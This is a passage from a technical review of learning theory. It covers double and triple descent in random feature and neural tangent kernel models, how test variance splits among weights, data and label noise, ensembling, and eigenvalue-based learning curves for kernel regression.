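Substituting h and clearing the fractions gives the polynomial equations that Adlam and Pennington state, but the form with h is easier to interpret. The first two terms on the right of the top equation are the explicit ridge and the ridge that K1 supplies. The number h is the normalised trace of the pencil's hidden-layer block and measures how much of K2 acts as it would in an infinitely wide network. It is near 0 when n1 is much smaller than m and near 1 when n1 is much larger.

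The errors follow from how the traces change with the ridge. On the training set, kernel ridge regression leaves the errors gamma Y(K + gamma I)⁻¹. When one subtracts the network's initial output during training, as Adlam and Pennington do in their "centred" version, the average of their squares is

training error = −gamma² (|b|² dtau2/dgamma + s dtau1/dgamma)

The test error against noise-free labels is

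test error = training error / (gamma tau1)² − s

Up to the constant s, the test error is the training error multiplied by a factor that depends only on the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix. This rescaled training error is the generalised cross-validation estimate, which statisticians have used since the 1970s. As gamma goes to zero, the training error shrinks with gamma², and their ratio stays finite.

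### The bump between two linear models

At both ends of the quadratic scale, the NTK is just linear ridge regression on the raw inputs. When n1 is much smaller than m but n0 n1 is much larger, h is 0 and only K1 matters. The kernel is then XᵀX/n0, with the ridge

(gamma/a + eta′ − zeta)/zeta

When n1 is much larger than m, h is 1 and the ridge is

(gamma + eta − zeta + a(eta′ − zeta)) / (zeta(1 + a))

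For the ReLU with a = 1/8 and no explicit ridge, the first expression equals 1 and the second is about 0.43. If nothing happened between the two ends, the error would change smoothly from one value to the other.

Solving the equations at intermediate widths gives a different result. The following values are for the centred ReLU model with n0 = m/8, a = 1/8, |b| = 1 and gamma = 0:

| n1/m | error without label noise | contribution of label noise |
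|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0.017 | 0.11 s |
| 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.19 s |
| 0.5 | 0.060 | 0.53 s |
| 1 | 0.048 | 0.58 s |
| 2 | 0.026 | 0.41 s |
| 10 | 0.008 | 0.18 s |
| infinite | 0.004 | 0.12 s |

The noise-free error more than triples before it falls, in a range where the network has hundreds or thousands of times as many parameters as it needs to fit the training data. Its highest value in the table is at n1 = m/2, while the contribution of label noise is largest at n1 = m.

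This bump is what remains of the random feature peak. K2 alone would produce a divergence at n1 = m, but K1 adds a(eta′ − zeta) to every eigenvalue and so acts as a ridge penalty on K2. Adlam and Pennington tested this explanation by varying a. With tanh activation, decreasing a made the bump grow until it resembled the sharp peak of the random feature model. ReLU behaves the same way. If a is 1 instead of 1/8, the noise-free error at n1 = m is 0.019, barely above the 0.017 at the narrow end.

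The formulas also show how fast the error falls with more data. For an infinitely wide network with noisy labels, the error approaches s n0/m, so doubling the number of examples halves it. Without noise, the error falls as 1/m², because with many examples a ridge of size r on the kernel XᵀX/n0 shrinks each fitted weight by a fraction of about r n0/m, and the error is the square of that fraction times |b|². This faster rate needs a purely linear target, since any nonlinear part acts as noise.

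If the width stays fixed while m grows, the error from noise approaches s(n0 + n1)/m. The network has about n0 n1 weights, but noise adds only as much error as it would in a regression with n0 + n1 weights, because K1 contributes only the n0 raw inputs and K2 contributes its n1 features.

### Simulations with finite networks

The theory assumes that n1 is comparable to m, so it says nothing about the peak at p = m. Adlam and Pennington had derived one peak at p = m for K2 alone, where p = n1, and one bump at p of order m² for the full kernel. They acknowledged that this did not prove that a single model has both, and used simulations to find out. All of them had a = 1/8:

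| method | m | n0 | activation | noise variance | trials | width where p = m | width where n1 = m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kernel regression | 24,000 | 3,000 | erf | 0 | 5 | 8 | 24,000 |
| kernel regression | 24,000 | 6,000 | smoothed staircase | 4 | 5 | 4 | 24,000 |
| kernel regression and gradient descent | 6,000 | 750 | ReLU | 0 | 20 | 8 | 6,000 |

Every curve had a peak near the smaller width and a bump near the larger one. In the ReLU experiment, a network with 8 hidden units has 6,008 weights for 6,000 examples, while one with 6,000 units has about 4.5 million. The theoretical curves agreed well with kernel regression for n1 near m.

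In the erf simulation, subtracting the initial output made a marked difference. An untrained network gives random outputs, and ordinary training corrects them on the training inputs but only partly on new ones. Adlam and Pennington concluded that the error left by these initial outputs may often dominate in very wide networks.

The lowest error was often at infinite width. The staircase experiment was an exception, with its minimum between m and m² parameters, and the ridge formulas explain why. The staircase has steep steps, so eta′ is large. At the narrow end, K1 adds a ridge of about 3.9, which happens to be close to the ideal ridge of 4 for noise of variance 4 and a linear target of variance 1. An infinitely wide network has a ridge of only about 0.64. After centring, the predicted error is 0.53 for the narrower network and 0.87 for the infinitely wide one.

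The networks trained by gradient descent showed the same sequence of peak and bump, but their errors differed noticeably from those of kernel regression. Adlam and Pennington expected this, since the kernel stays fixed during training only in very wide networks. The gap narrowed at large widths.

A theorem in Montanari and Zhong (2020), *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, suggests why the trouble is worst for narrow networks. It covers networks with smooth activations and fixed output weights whose output is multiplied by a fixed factor, so that small changes in the weights have a larger effect. Gradient descent is guaranteed to converge quickly to an exact fit if this factor is at least of order m/√(n0 n1). Near the peak at p = m, the guarantee requires a factor of order √m. At n1 = m, a factor that does not grow with m is enough.

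### Does the second bump matter elsewhere?

Montanari and Zhong also studied the test error of K1 alone, for inputs drawn uniformly from a sphere. They proved that this error settles to its infinite-width value once n0 n1 exceeds m by logarithmic factors. When m is much smaller than n0², that value is the error of linear regression with the same built-in ridge as in Adlam and Pennington's narrow limit. In simulations with n0 = 20, the error peaked where n0 n1 = m and then fell quickly to a plateau. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) gives the same rule, that a network is wide enough once its parameters far outnumber its training examples.

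Whether a second bump appears depends on how the network is parameterised as well as on its size. Montanari and Zhong's results seem to leave no room for one, and they remark that including the output weights would leave those results "essentially unchanged", since there are so few of them. But their scaling differs from that of Adlam and Pennington, who divide each input by √n0 before it reaches the first-layer weights, which makes K1 and K2 similar in size. Montanari and Zhong give each hidden unit a weight vector of length one and leave the input undivided. The gradient with respect to the first-layer weights is then about √n0 times larger, so K1 is about n0 times as large as K2. In Adlam and Pennington's formulas, this is like letting the quantity a grow with n0, which makes the bump disappear.

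There is still no exact formula for the full kernel's error at the p = m peak. Benigni and Paquette (2025), in *Eigenvalue distribution of the Neural Tangent Kernel in the quadratic scaling*, took a step towards one by letting m grow in proportion to n0 n1, with n1/n0 fixed. In this limit K1 no longer reduces to a linear kernel. They showed that its eigenvalues follow a generalised Marchenko-Pastur law in which m/(n0 n1) replaces the usual ratio, and that K2 has too low a rank to affect the overall distribution. They did not calculate a test error. Width and input dimension both grow like √m in their limit, whereas the peak in the 2020 simulations occurred at a width of 4 or 8 with input dimensions in or near the thousands, a regime still studied only by simulation.

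Evidence from practical networks is indirect. *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (2020) reports that one type of convolutional network for images predicted best at an intermediate width, although every width tested had more parameters than needed to fit the data. The paper argues that such networks may benefit from their convolutional structure only when they are narrow enough to depart from frozen-kernel behaviour. This mechanism differs from that of the abundant regime, though the results could look similar.

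*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that even ordinary double descent generally does not appear when researchers measure how language models and vision transformers improve with size. Early stopping, which halts training before the model fits the noise, may be the reason. A ridge penalty has a similar effect and would also flatten the smaller second bump. The 2020 simulations therefore still seem to be the main experimental evidence for that bump.

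### The other triple descent

*Triple descent and the Two Kinds of Overfitting* (d'Ascoli, Sagun and Biroli, 2020) used the name for a different curve, the test error of a network of fixed size as the number of examples m increases. In the random feature model, this curve can peak when m equals the input dimension n0 and again when m equals the number of hidden units n1. In one of the paper's examples, the activation is tanh, the noise has five times the variance of the signal, and n1 is ten times n0, so the second peak occurs at ten times as many examples as the first.

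The peak at m = n1 is the usual interpolation peak. The one at m = n0 comes from linear regression, which has its interpolation threshold there. At m = n0 the smallest eigenvalues of the features' linear part approach zero, but the noise part raises them as a ridge penalty would, so the peak is low and rounded. It is visible only if the labels are very noisy and the activation is close to linear, as tanh is, with zeta about 92% of eta.

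The two peaks also behave differently. Without label noise, the peak at m = n0 vanishes while the one at m = n1 remains. Adding a ridge penalty or averaging ten networks with different random weights lowers the peak at m = n1 but barely changes the one at m = n0. d'Ascoli and colleagues confirmed much of this in fully trained networks with three layers of weights and n0 = 196. The peak at m = n0 appeared early in training and the interpolation peak much later, because gradient descent is slow to fit directions with small eigenvalues. On CIFAR-10, they found a broad region of high error below m = n0 instead of a clean peak.

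Adlam and Pennington's own learning curves have similar humps at m = n0 and m = n1 when the labels are noisy. They warn against treating these as triple descent in their sense, because n0 and n1 are proportional to each other and both humps occur where p is of order m². The two peaks in their triple descent appear as the width varies. These peaks come from the two layers and move further apart as the problem size grows.

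Extra peaks can also come from the data. *New Multiple Descent Phenomena Induced by Heterogeneous Data* (2026) derives a triple descent for random features without any nonlinearity. The training set only has to mix examples on two very different scales, as might happen if two hospitals recorded the same measurements in different units.

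## 2020: splitting the variance by its sources

The formulas so far give the height of the random-feature peak but not its cause. A random-feature model has three sources of randomness: its first-layer weights, the training inputs and the label noise. It matters which of them makes the predictions vary, because averaging over more networks reduces the variation due to the weights but not the variation due to the data. Between 2018 and 2020, several groups divided the error among these sources and reached conclusions that seem to contradict one another. Their calculations are compatible, but they defined "bias" and "variance" differently, since neither term has a single meaning when more than one thing is random.

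### An example with two sources

Suppose a model's prediction at some input is P + D + PD, where P and D are independent standard normal variables representing the initial weights and the training data. The prediction has variance 3. To measure the effect of the data, one can first average over P, which leaves D, with variance 1. The other 2 is the average variance when D is fixed and P varies, since that variance is (1 + D)², which averages to 2. So the initial weights seem to cause two thirds of the variance.

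But P and D play identical roles. Averaging over D first assigns a variance of 1 to the weights and 2 to the data, so the data now seem to cause two thirds of the total. Both calculations correctly apply the law of total variance, by which the total equals the variance of the conditional average plus the average of the conditional variance. They differ in where they count the variance of the product PD. This product has variance 1 and vanishes when averaged over either factor, so its variance is assigned to whichever source one averages over first. If PD has its own term, the variance splits into three equal parts and the order no longer matters.

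### Competing definitions

Mei and Montanari averaged over the label noise alone and counted all other variation as bias, so their bias diverges at the interpolation threshold. Adlam and Pennington object that bias should measure how wrong the model's assumptions are, and so should fall as the model gains capacity. In *Double Trouble in Double Descent*, d'Ascoli, Refinetti and colleagues (2020) accept Mei and Montanari's definition for a fixed set of random features, but they count the random initialisation that produces a neural network's features as a further source of variance.

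Rocks and Mehta (2022), in *Bias-variance decomposition of overparameterized regression with random linear features*, use definitions of bias and variance that are closer to the textbook ones. They compute both over training sets with the first-layer weights held fixed, then average each over the weights.

In *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018) treated both the data and the initialisation as random and split the variance of the predictions by the law of total variance. Their "variance due to sampling" is the variance across training sets after averaging the predictions over infinitely many initialisations. Their "variance due to optimization" is the variance across initialisations for a fixed training set, averaged over training sets. This split is the first of the two calculations in the example, so it includes any joint effect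 of initialisation and data in the variance due to optimization.

Neal and colleagues measured these quantities in fully trained networks with one hidden layer, using handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and house numbers (SVHN). To split the variance, they trained 100 networks at each width. Bias and total variance both fell as the networks widened. The sampling part of the variance rose slowly and then levelled off, while the optimisation part shrank once the networks had more parameters than needed. Total variance fell with width even with only 100 training digits, but it did not follow the same trend when they varied depth. They also re-examined the 1992 paper by Stuart Geman and two colleagues that had established the trade-off for neural networks, and found that its experiments did not show variance rising with width. Geman's group had attributed the discrepancy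 to convergence problems.

d'Ascoli and colleagues calculated a three-way split for the random feature model with the replica method. They took the scatter from label noise first, then what remained from the initial weights, then what remained from the training inputs. The noise and initialisation parts diverged at the threshold and the sampling part stayed finite, so they attributed double descent to noise and initialisation. Their formulas matched numerical estimates closely at an input dimension of only 200. But a different order of averaging would have moved the divergence.

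### The subset-sum rule

In 2020, Adlam and Pennington gave the joint effects their own terms, and Lin and Dobriban (2020) independently did the same in *What Causes the Test Error?*. Both groups used analysis of variance, a classical method for separating the effects of several factors in an experiment.

Write P for the initial weights, X for the training inputs, ε for the label noise and ŷ for the prediction at a test input. Choose any set of these sources, hold them fixed and average the prediction over the rest. The variance of that average must equal the sum of the terms for all non-empty subsets of the chosen set. Applied to one source at a time, then to pairs, then to all three, this rule gives

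V_P = Var E[ŷ | P], and likewise V_X and V_ε

V_PX = Var E[ŷ | P, X] − V_P − V_X, and likewise V_Pε and V_Xε

V_PXε = Var ŷ − V_P − V_X − V_ε − V_PX − V_Pε − V_Xε

where every variance is also averaged over test inputs. Three sources have seven non-empty subsets, so there are seven equations for seven terms, and the solution is unique.

Adlam and Pennington also proved that no term can be negative, so each one is a genuine share of the variance. For two sources P and D, take a second independent draw of each, P′ and D′, and compare the four possible models:

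V_PD = ¼ E [ŷ(P, D) − ŷ(P′, D) − ŷ(P, D′) + ŷ(P′, D′)]²

Terms that depend on P alone or D alone cancel inside the bracket. In the example, the bracket equals (P − P′)(D − D′), whose mean square is 4, so V_PD = 1.

One also calculates the terms by comparing models that share some ingredients. If two networks have the same initial weights but independent training sets, the covariance of their predictions is V_P. In the random feature model, such a covariance is a trace containing the inverses of two different but related kernel matrices. Adlam and Pennington evaluated these traces with larger versions of the linear pencils they had used for the neural tangent kernel.

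### The terms for random features

Their theorem covers isotropic Gaussian inputs and a linear target with |b| = 1, in the proportional limit. It uses the traces tau1 and tau2 from the previous section, now for the random feature kernel alone, and their derivatives tau1′ and tau2′ with respect to gamma:

bias B = (tau2/tau1)²

V_P = tau2′/tau1′ − B

V_X = phi B (tau1 − tau2)² / (tau1² − phi (tau1 − tau2)²)

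V_PX = −tau2′/tau1² − B − V_P − V_X

V_Xε = s V_X/B

V_PXε = s (−tau1′/tau1² − 1) − V_Xε

The remaining two terms, V_ε and V_Pε, are zero. An error in a label shifts the fit along the direction of its input, forwards or backwards. These shifts cancel when averaged over random draws of the inputs with the label errors held fixed.

With no ridge the formulas become much simpler. Let u be the solution between 0 and 1 of

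(1 − u)(1 + (eta − zeta)/(zeta u)) = min(n1, m)/n0

Below the threshold, u is the missed fraction, written D in the earlier derivation of the test error. The model's prediction, averaged over weights, inputs and noise, is (1 − u) b·x, so the bias is u². The initial weights alone contribute a variance V_P = u(1 − u), because some draws of the features capture more of b·x than others. The bias and V_P add up to u, the error that would remain with unlimited data.

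Above the threshold, the right-hand side of the equation is m/n0, whatever the width. So the bias falls until n1 reaches m and then stays constant. Adlam and Pennington proved that the bias never rises with width in the ridgeless case.

The divergence comes entirely from the terms that join the initial weights with the training inputs. With r = n1/m, these are

below the threshold: V_PX = u r/(1 − r) − V_X and V_PXε = s r/(1 − r) − V_Xε

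above the threshold: V_PX = u/(r − 1) − V_P and V_PXε = s/(r − 1)

For the ReLU with m = 3n0 and no ridge, the formulas give:

| n1/m | bias | V_P | V_X | V_PX | V_Xε | V_PXε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.631 | 0.163 | 0.009 | 0.079 | 0.01 s | 0.10 s |
| 0.36 | 0.177 | 0.244 | 0.022 | 0.214 | 0.13 s | 0.44 s |
| 0.9 | 0.027 | 0.137 | 0.008 | 1.461 | 0.30 s | 8.70 s |
| 1.1 | 0.021 | 0.109 | 0.007 | 1.339 | 0.32 s | 10.0 s |
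| 2 | 0.021 | 0.053 | 0.007 | 0.092 | 0.32 s | 1.00 s |
| 10 | 0.021 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.32 s | 0.11 s |
| infinite | 0.021 | 0 | 0.007 | 0 | 0.32 s | 0 |

V_PX diverges even when s = 0, so double descent does not need label noise. Noise adds a second diverging term, which fits the observation that noisy labels also raise the peak in deep networks. The terms that depend only on the data, V_X and V_Xε, stop changing at the threshold. With noisy labels, the sum of these two terms rises and then levels off, as the sampling variance did in Neal and colleagues' trained networks.

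One can now translate between the definitions. For the same ReLU model at n1 = 1.1m with s = 0.2, the test error is 3.54 under all of them, but they divide it very differently:

| definition | bias | variance |
|---|---|---|
| Mei and Montanari | 1.48 | 2.06 |
| Rocks and Mehta | 0.13 | 3.41 |
| Neal and colleagues | 0.02 | sampling 0.07, optimisation 3.45 |
| law of total variance in the other order | 0.02 | sampling 3.41, initialisation 0.11 |
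| d'Ascoli and colleagues | 0.02 | noise 2.06, initialisation 1.45, sampling 0.01 |

The third and fourth rows show the same contradiction as the P + D + PD example, but with a much larger joint term. Neither the weights nor the data cause much variance on their own.

### Why the joint terms are so large

Lin and Dobriban found the same pattern in a different model, which suggests that it does not depend on the details of the model. Their network has no nonlinearity, and its first layer projects the input onto n1 random orthogonal directions, with n1 at most n0. In one example, they set n1/n0 = 0.8, used a small ridge and split the variance among its sources in different orders. The inputs looked dominant over a wide range of sample sizes when the order was label noise, inputs, initialisation, but the initialisation looked dominant when the last two were swapped. They proved that as the ridge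 goes to zero at the threshold, only two terms diverge, the joint term for inputs and initialisation and the joint term for all three sources.

They called the size of these terms surprising and wrote that they did "not fully understand" it. The small eigenvalues that cause the peak at least partly explain it. The weights and the inputs together determine which directions in feature space have these small eigenvalues and which way the amplified noise shifts the prediction. Redrawing either one changes the direction of the error, so averaging over either one removes it.

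This also explains why a ridge penalty helps so much, since it limits the amplification. Lin and Dobriban calculated that the best value of gamma/m in their model is

(n0/m)(1 − n1/n0 + s/|b|²)

With this ridge, the joint terms are small, V_P and V_X make up much of the variance, and the total error never rises as the network widens. If the bias is u²|b|², the variance is u(1 − u)|b|², and the bias neither vanishes relative to the variance nor becomes equal to it. The same formulas relate the bias and V_P in the ridgeless random feature model below the threshold.

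Adlam and Pennington extended their theorem to the full neural tangent kernel, for which no term diverges at n1 = m. In an example with tanh activation, V_P, V_PX and V_PXε each peak slightly below n1 = m, and together they produce the second bump in the test error. Averaging over many training sets would remove all the variance except V_P, so part of the bump would remain. Unless subtracted, the network's random initial outputs add only to V_P and V_PX.

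### Ensembles and bagging

The split predicts how much one gains by averaging several models. Suppose one draws k_P sets of initial weights and k_D training sets, fits a model to every combination and averages all k_P k_D predictions. The bias stays the same and the variance becomes

V_P/k_P + (V_X + V_ε + V_Xε)/k_D + (V_PX + V_Pε + V_PXε)/(k_P k_D)

In the example with P + D + PD, averaging over ten draws each of P and D reduces the variance from 3 to 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.21.

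Averaging over initial weights is known as ensembling, and Adlam and Pennington call averaging over training sets bagging. Either one suppresses the peak, because the diverging terms shrink as either k_P or k_D grows. In Adlam and Pennington's simulations, the peak shrank as either number grew, as the formula predicts. The simulations used tanh activation, n0 = 8,192, m = 16,384, a signal-to-noise ratio of 5 and a ridge constant of 10⁻⁶.

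For a fixed number of models k_P k_D, the joint terms are the same however one divides the budget. The best division therefore depends only on the other terms:

k_D/k_P = (V_X + V_ε + V_Xε)/V_P

Narrow networks benefit more from extra initialisations, and wide ones from extra training sets. In the ReLU example with s = 0.2, the best ratio is about fourteen initialisations per training set at n1 = 0.1m and about seven training sets per initialisation at n1 = 10m.

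The formula for bagging assumes that the training sets are independent. In practice, bagging usually resamples a single training set, so the samples overlap. Someone with ten independent training sets could also pool them. In the ReLU example at n1 = 1.1m, a single model has an error of 3.54. Averaging over ten training sets with the same initial weights reduces the error to 0.47, while fitting one network of the same width to all ten sets together reduces it to 0.17. The calculation is therefore more useful for locating the source of the peak than for deciding how to use extra data.

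Ensembling reduces the error without new data. In the same example, averaging networks from ten initialisations brings it down to 0.44, and averaging infinitely many brings it down to 0.092, the error of a single infinitely wide network. d'Ascoli and colleagues noted that beyond the threshold, with almost no ridge, an infinite ensemble behaves like the infinite-width kernel. Below the threshold, it behaves like that kernel with a larger ridge. This ridge grows without bound as the individual networks become narrower, so averaging cannot make up for networks that are too small.

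D'Ascoli and colleagues also tested the idea on five-layer networks trained to tell even from odd class labels in CIFAR-10, with each image reduced to ten numbers. Multiplying the network's output by a large constant kept the weights close to their initial values. With a factor of 100, averaging 20 networks made the error roughly flat beyond the threshold, as in the random feature model. With a factor of 10, which lets the weights move further, the averaged error dipped near the threshold and then rose with width. They suggested that narrower networks benefited from learned features, which the random feature model leaves out.

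### Several networks or one larger one

An ensemble of k networks has k times as many features as one of its members, so the fair comparison is with a single network of width k n1. Above the threshold and without a ridge, the formulas settle the matter. Everything that depends on the width adds up to (u + s)/(n1/m − 1), and ensembling divides all of it by k. The excess error over an infinitely wide network is therefore

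k networks of width n1: (u + s)/(k n1/m − k)

one network of width k n1: (u + s)/(k n1/m − 1)

The single network always does better, but the difference is small when each member of the ensemble is already much wider than m. With four networks at n1 = 10m, the denominator is 36 for the ensemble and 39 for the single network.

Below the threshold, an ensemble of two networks can have a lower error than one network of twice the width. When n1 = m/2, for example, the ensemble has a finite error, but the wider network is exactly at the peak. d'Ascoli and colleagues saw this when they compared the two options over a range of sample sizes with a tiny fixed ridge. Doubling the width moved the peak to a larger sample size, and the ensemble did better around the new peak. With plenty of data, doubling the width did better, but ensembling takes less computation. If the time to invert a matrix grows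 as the cube of its size, two inversions of size n1 take a quarter as long as one of size 2n1.

Ensembles lose their advantage near the peak when the ridge is tuned. In *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles*, Ruben, Tong and colleagues (2024) divided a fixed total number of features equally among k networks and chose the best ridge for each k. They proved that the predicted error increases with k, so a single network is best. They show that if the ridge is adjusted to keep the bias constant, widening a network reduces the variance faster than adding networks does. The proof starts from an error formula that replaces the random features with Gaussian ones, a step that others had justified rigorously only for a single network.

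They split 1,024 ReLU features among k networks, for various values of k, and trained them to separate two groups of CIFAR-10 classes. The best achievable error rose with k every time. For small training sets, the increase was slight until each network's width fell to about the number of examples, but for large training sets the width mattered much more. The ensembles did stay close to their best error over a wider range of ridge values, which could help when tuning is difficult.

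Ruben and colleagues conclude that if an ensemble of random feature models beats a single model of the same total size, the ridge must be badly chosen. They do not claim this for networks that learn their features. In earlier experiments on such networks, larger ensembles or models sometimes did worse. Ruben and colleagues attribute these exceptions to feature learning, because networks with fixed features reduce to kernel methods. Their theorem also assumes that all members see the same data and perform the same task, so it does not cover mixture-of-experts models, in which different parts specialise.

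### Inputs with structure

The theorem on the variance terms requires isotropic inputs. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2024) extended the split to random feature models whose inputs have any covariance. It used the S-transform, a function from free probability that describes the eigenvalues of a product of two unrelated random matrices. A finite training set and a finite set of features each in effect multiply the true covariance matrix by a random matrix. Each multiplication acts like an increase in the ridge, and the S-transform gives the factor of that increase.

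For features without a nonlinearity, no ridge, and m smaller than both n0 and n1, the width enters their error formula only through

(c + s)/(n1/m − 1)

where c depends on the covariance, the target and m. This is the isotropic result with c in place of u, so the comparison between several networks and one larger one carries over to structured data. Atanasov and colleagues also simulated the isotropic linear case with 25 training sets and 25 initialisations, and the separate variance terms agreed closely with the theory. With structured inputs, they found that the variance from the random features can limit how fast the error falls even when the network has more features than examples.

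## 2020–2022: eigenvalues of the data and the direction of the target

When the inputs vary equally in every direction, the error of a linear or random feature model depends on the length of the target vector b but not on its direction. In real data such as photographs, the inputs vary a lot along a few directions and very little along thousands of others, and the labels often depend mostly on those few directions. Between 2020 and 2022, several groups worked out the test error for data of this kind.

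Let λ_i be the i-th eigenvalue of the true covariance matrix of the inputs, and let β_i be the component of b along the corresponding eigenvector. The inputs have variance λ_i along that eigenvector, so that direction contributes λ_i β_i² to the variance of the target.

### The effective ridge

With unlimited data, a ridge penalty of c per sample multiplies each β_i by λ_i/(λ_i + c). With a finite sample, the average fit has the same form, but a larger constant, the effective ridge kappa, replaces c.

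One can find kappa by removing a single training example x. The fitted weights depend on the inverse of A = XXᵀ + gamma I. Let A₀ be the same matrix without x, so that A = A₀ + xxᵀ. Then a standard identity gives

A⁻¹x = A₀⁻¹x / (1 + δ), where δ = xᵀA₀⁻¹x

In high dimensions δ adds up contributions from many coordinates, so it is nearly the same for every example. Each example therefore counts as only 1/(1 + δ) of an example, and inside the inverse one can replace XXᵀ with m/(1 + δ) times the true covariance. Dividing by m/(1 + δ) leaves the true covariance plus kappa I, where kappa = (1 + δ) gamma/m. Expressing δ through the eigenvalues gives

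kappa = gamma/m + (kappa/m) × the sum of λ_i/(λ_i + kappa)

Louart and colleagues' result for fixed data has the same structure, with random weights in place of random examples.

Each term of the sum is close to 1 if λ_i is much larger than kappa and close to 0 if it is much smaller, so the sum roughly counts the directions that the model learns. The equation is easier to read after multiplying by m/kappa:

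m = the sum of λ_i/(λ_i + kappa) + gamma/kappa

The right-hand side falls as kappa grows, so there is only one positive solution. If there are more directions than examples, kappa is positive even when gamma is zero, because at kappa = 0 the sum would equal n0, which exceeds the number of examples. For isotropic inputs of variance one, the ridgeless solution is phi − 1.

### The error formula

Without label noise, the test error is

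(d kappa / d(gamma/m)) × kappa² × the sum of λ_i β_i²/(λ_i + kappa)²

The bias is kappa² times the sum. The average fit misses a fraction kappa/(λ_i + kappa) of each β_i, and the square of the missed part, weighted by the variance of the inputs along direction i, is its contribution to the error.

The derivative in front accounts for the variance and equals 1/(1 − f), where f is 1/m times the sum of [λ_i/(λ_i + kappa)]². Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021) found in *The Eigenlearning Framework* that the scatter of the fitted coefficients is proportional to the test error itself, because whatever the model gets wrong about the target disturbs the fit just as label noise would. The variance is f times the test error, so the test error equals the bias plus f times the test error. Solving this gives the factor 1/(1 − f).

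The model cannot predict label noise, so noise of variance s adds s to the bias before the multiplication by 1/(1 − f). Subtracting s afterwards gives the error against the noise-free target, so noise contributes s f/(1 − f). The error can diverge as f approaches 1, which happens when the model learns m directions completely and the rest not at all. For isotropic inputs, the formula reduces to the earlier results for linear regression.

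Simon and colleagues trace the formula to Peter Sollich's work on Gaussian processes around 2001. Statisticians derived equivalent results for linear regression.

### An example with strong and weak directions

Suppose that the inputs have 100 strong directions with eigenvalue 1 and 10,000 weak ones with eigenvalue 0.001. There is no ridge penalty, and the target has variance one, either all in the strong directions or all in the weak ones. The formulas give:

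| m | kappa | error, target in strong directions | error, target in weak directions | contribution of label noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.6 | 0.80 | 1.19 | 0.19 s |
| 50 | 1.35 | 0.52 | 1.57 | 0.57 s |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 2.13 | 1.15 s |
| 200 | 0.091 | 0.012 | 1.70 | 0.74 s |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.0001 | 1.01 | 0.22 s |
| 5,000 | 0.0010 | below 0.00001 | 0.52 | 1.00 s |
| 9,000 | 0.0001 | below 0.00001 | 0.11 | 8.2 s |

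At m = 200, kappa is about 0.091, which lies between the two eigenvalues. The model recovers 92% of each strong component and 1% of each weak one, and the bias is multiplied by 1.74. For a target in the strong directions, the error is 1.74 × 0.084², or 0.012. With isotropic inputs in the same 10,100 dimensions, the error would be 0.98.

When the target lies in the weak directions, the error is 1.70, compared with 1 for predicting zero everywhere. The model misses nearly all of the target, which adds about 1 to the error, and wrongly fits a signal in the strong directions, which adds about 0.7. The error rises with more data until m is about 110, and it takes more than 1,000 examples to bring it below 1.

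Simon and colleagues worked out when a few examples are worse than none. The error on a target along direction i initially rises with m if

λ_i < (the sum of λ_j²) / (2 × (the sum of λ_j + gamma))

Here the threshold is about 0.45. They distinguish this effect from double descent, which requires a finite number of nonzero eigenvalues or a sharp drop among them. A rise at small m can happen with any set of eigenvalues if the target lies along an eigenvector with a small enough eigenvalue.

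The weak directions also change how the model fits the strong ones. At m = 200 each weak eigenvalue is much smaller than kappa, so the 10,000 weak terms in the equation for kappa add up to about 10/kappa, the same term that an explicit ridge constant of gamma = 10 would contribute. Least squares on the strong directions alone would have no bias and a noise contribution of 1.00 s. Including the weak directions adds an error of 0.012 but reduces the noise contribution to 0.74 s, so they improve the fit when s exceeds about 0.05, even though they contain no information about the target.

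Without noise, this built-in ridge is too large. Setting gamma to −5 would cancel part of it and reduce the error from 0.012 to about 0.004. Dmitry Kobak and two colleagues argued in 2020 that the best ridge penalty for real high-dimensional data can be zero or negative for this reason.

### From input directions to kernel eigenfunctions

Kernel regression is linear regression on a list of features, so the same formula applies with the kernel's eigenvalues. Multiplying an eigenfunction of the kernel by K(x, x′) and averaging over random inputs x′ gives the same function times a constant, its eigenvalue λ_i. λ_i β_i² becomes the variance of the target along the i-th eigenfunction. The target can now be nonlinear, since eigenfunctions usually are.

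Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, derived the error in this form in two ways. They first calculated how adding a single example changes the average of an inverse matrix, then treated m as continuous and solved the resulting differential equation. They also used the replica method, and the two derivations, both of which involve approximations, gave the same answer. The paper also shows that an additional example reduces the error by a larger percentage along eigenfunctions with larger eigenvalues, an effect known as spectral bias.

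For a fully connected network and inputs spread evenly over a sphere, the eigenfunctions of the neural tangent kernel are polynomials, and those of lower degree tend to have larger eigenvalues. The network should therefore need more examples to learn the higher-degree parts of a target. Bordelon and colleagues trained networks with 10,000 hidden units on 30-dimensional inputs, using targets of a single degree, and the test errors followed the predicted curves. The prediction also held for deeper networks with only 500 units per hidden layer. These networks began to learn a quadratic target only after about 200 examples and learned nothing of a fourth-degree target over the range tested.

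Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020) gave a more general account in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*. They measured alignment by ranking the eigenfunctions from largest eigenvalue to smallest and plotting the fraction of the target's variance in the first *k* against *k*. If one target's curve is higher than another's at every point, its error relative to its variance is lower at every sample size when the labels have no noise.

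They tested the idea on handwritten digits, using the neural tangent kernel of a two-layer network. The kernel needed fewer examples to tell zeros from ones than to tell eights from nines. Its eigenvalues were almost the same for both tasks, but the cumulative curve rose faster for zeros and ones. A Gaussian kernel showed the same pattern on digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, with similar eigenvalues but very different cumulative curves. The predicted errors closely matched the measured ones in each case. When they added label noise of variance 0.5, the error peaked as the sample grew, and the peak came entirely from the variance part of the error.

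These are strong tests of the formula, but not forecasts from training data alone. To calculate the eigenvalues and the target's components, one needs the whole distribution of inputs and labels. For the digits, Bordelon and colleagues took 8,000 images, test images included, to be the entire distribution. (Later work estimated these quantities from the training set.)

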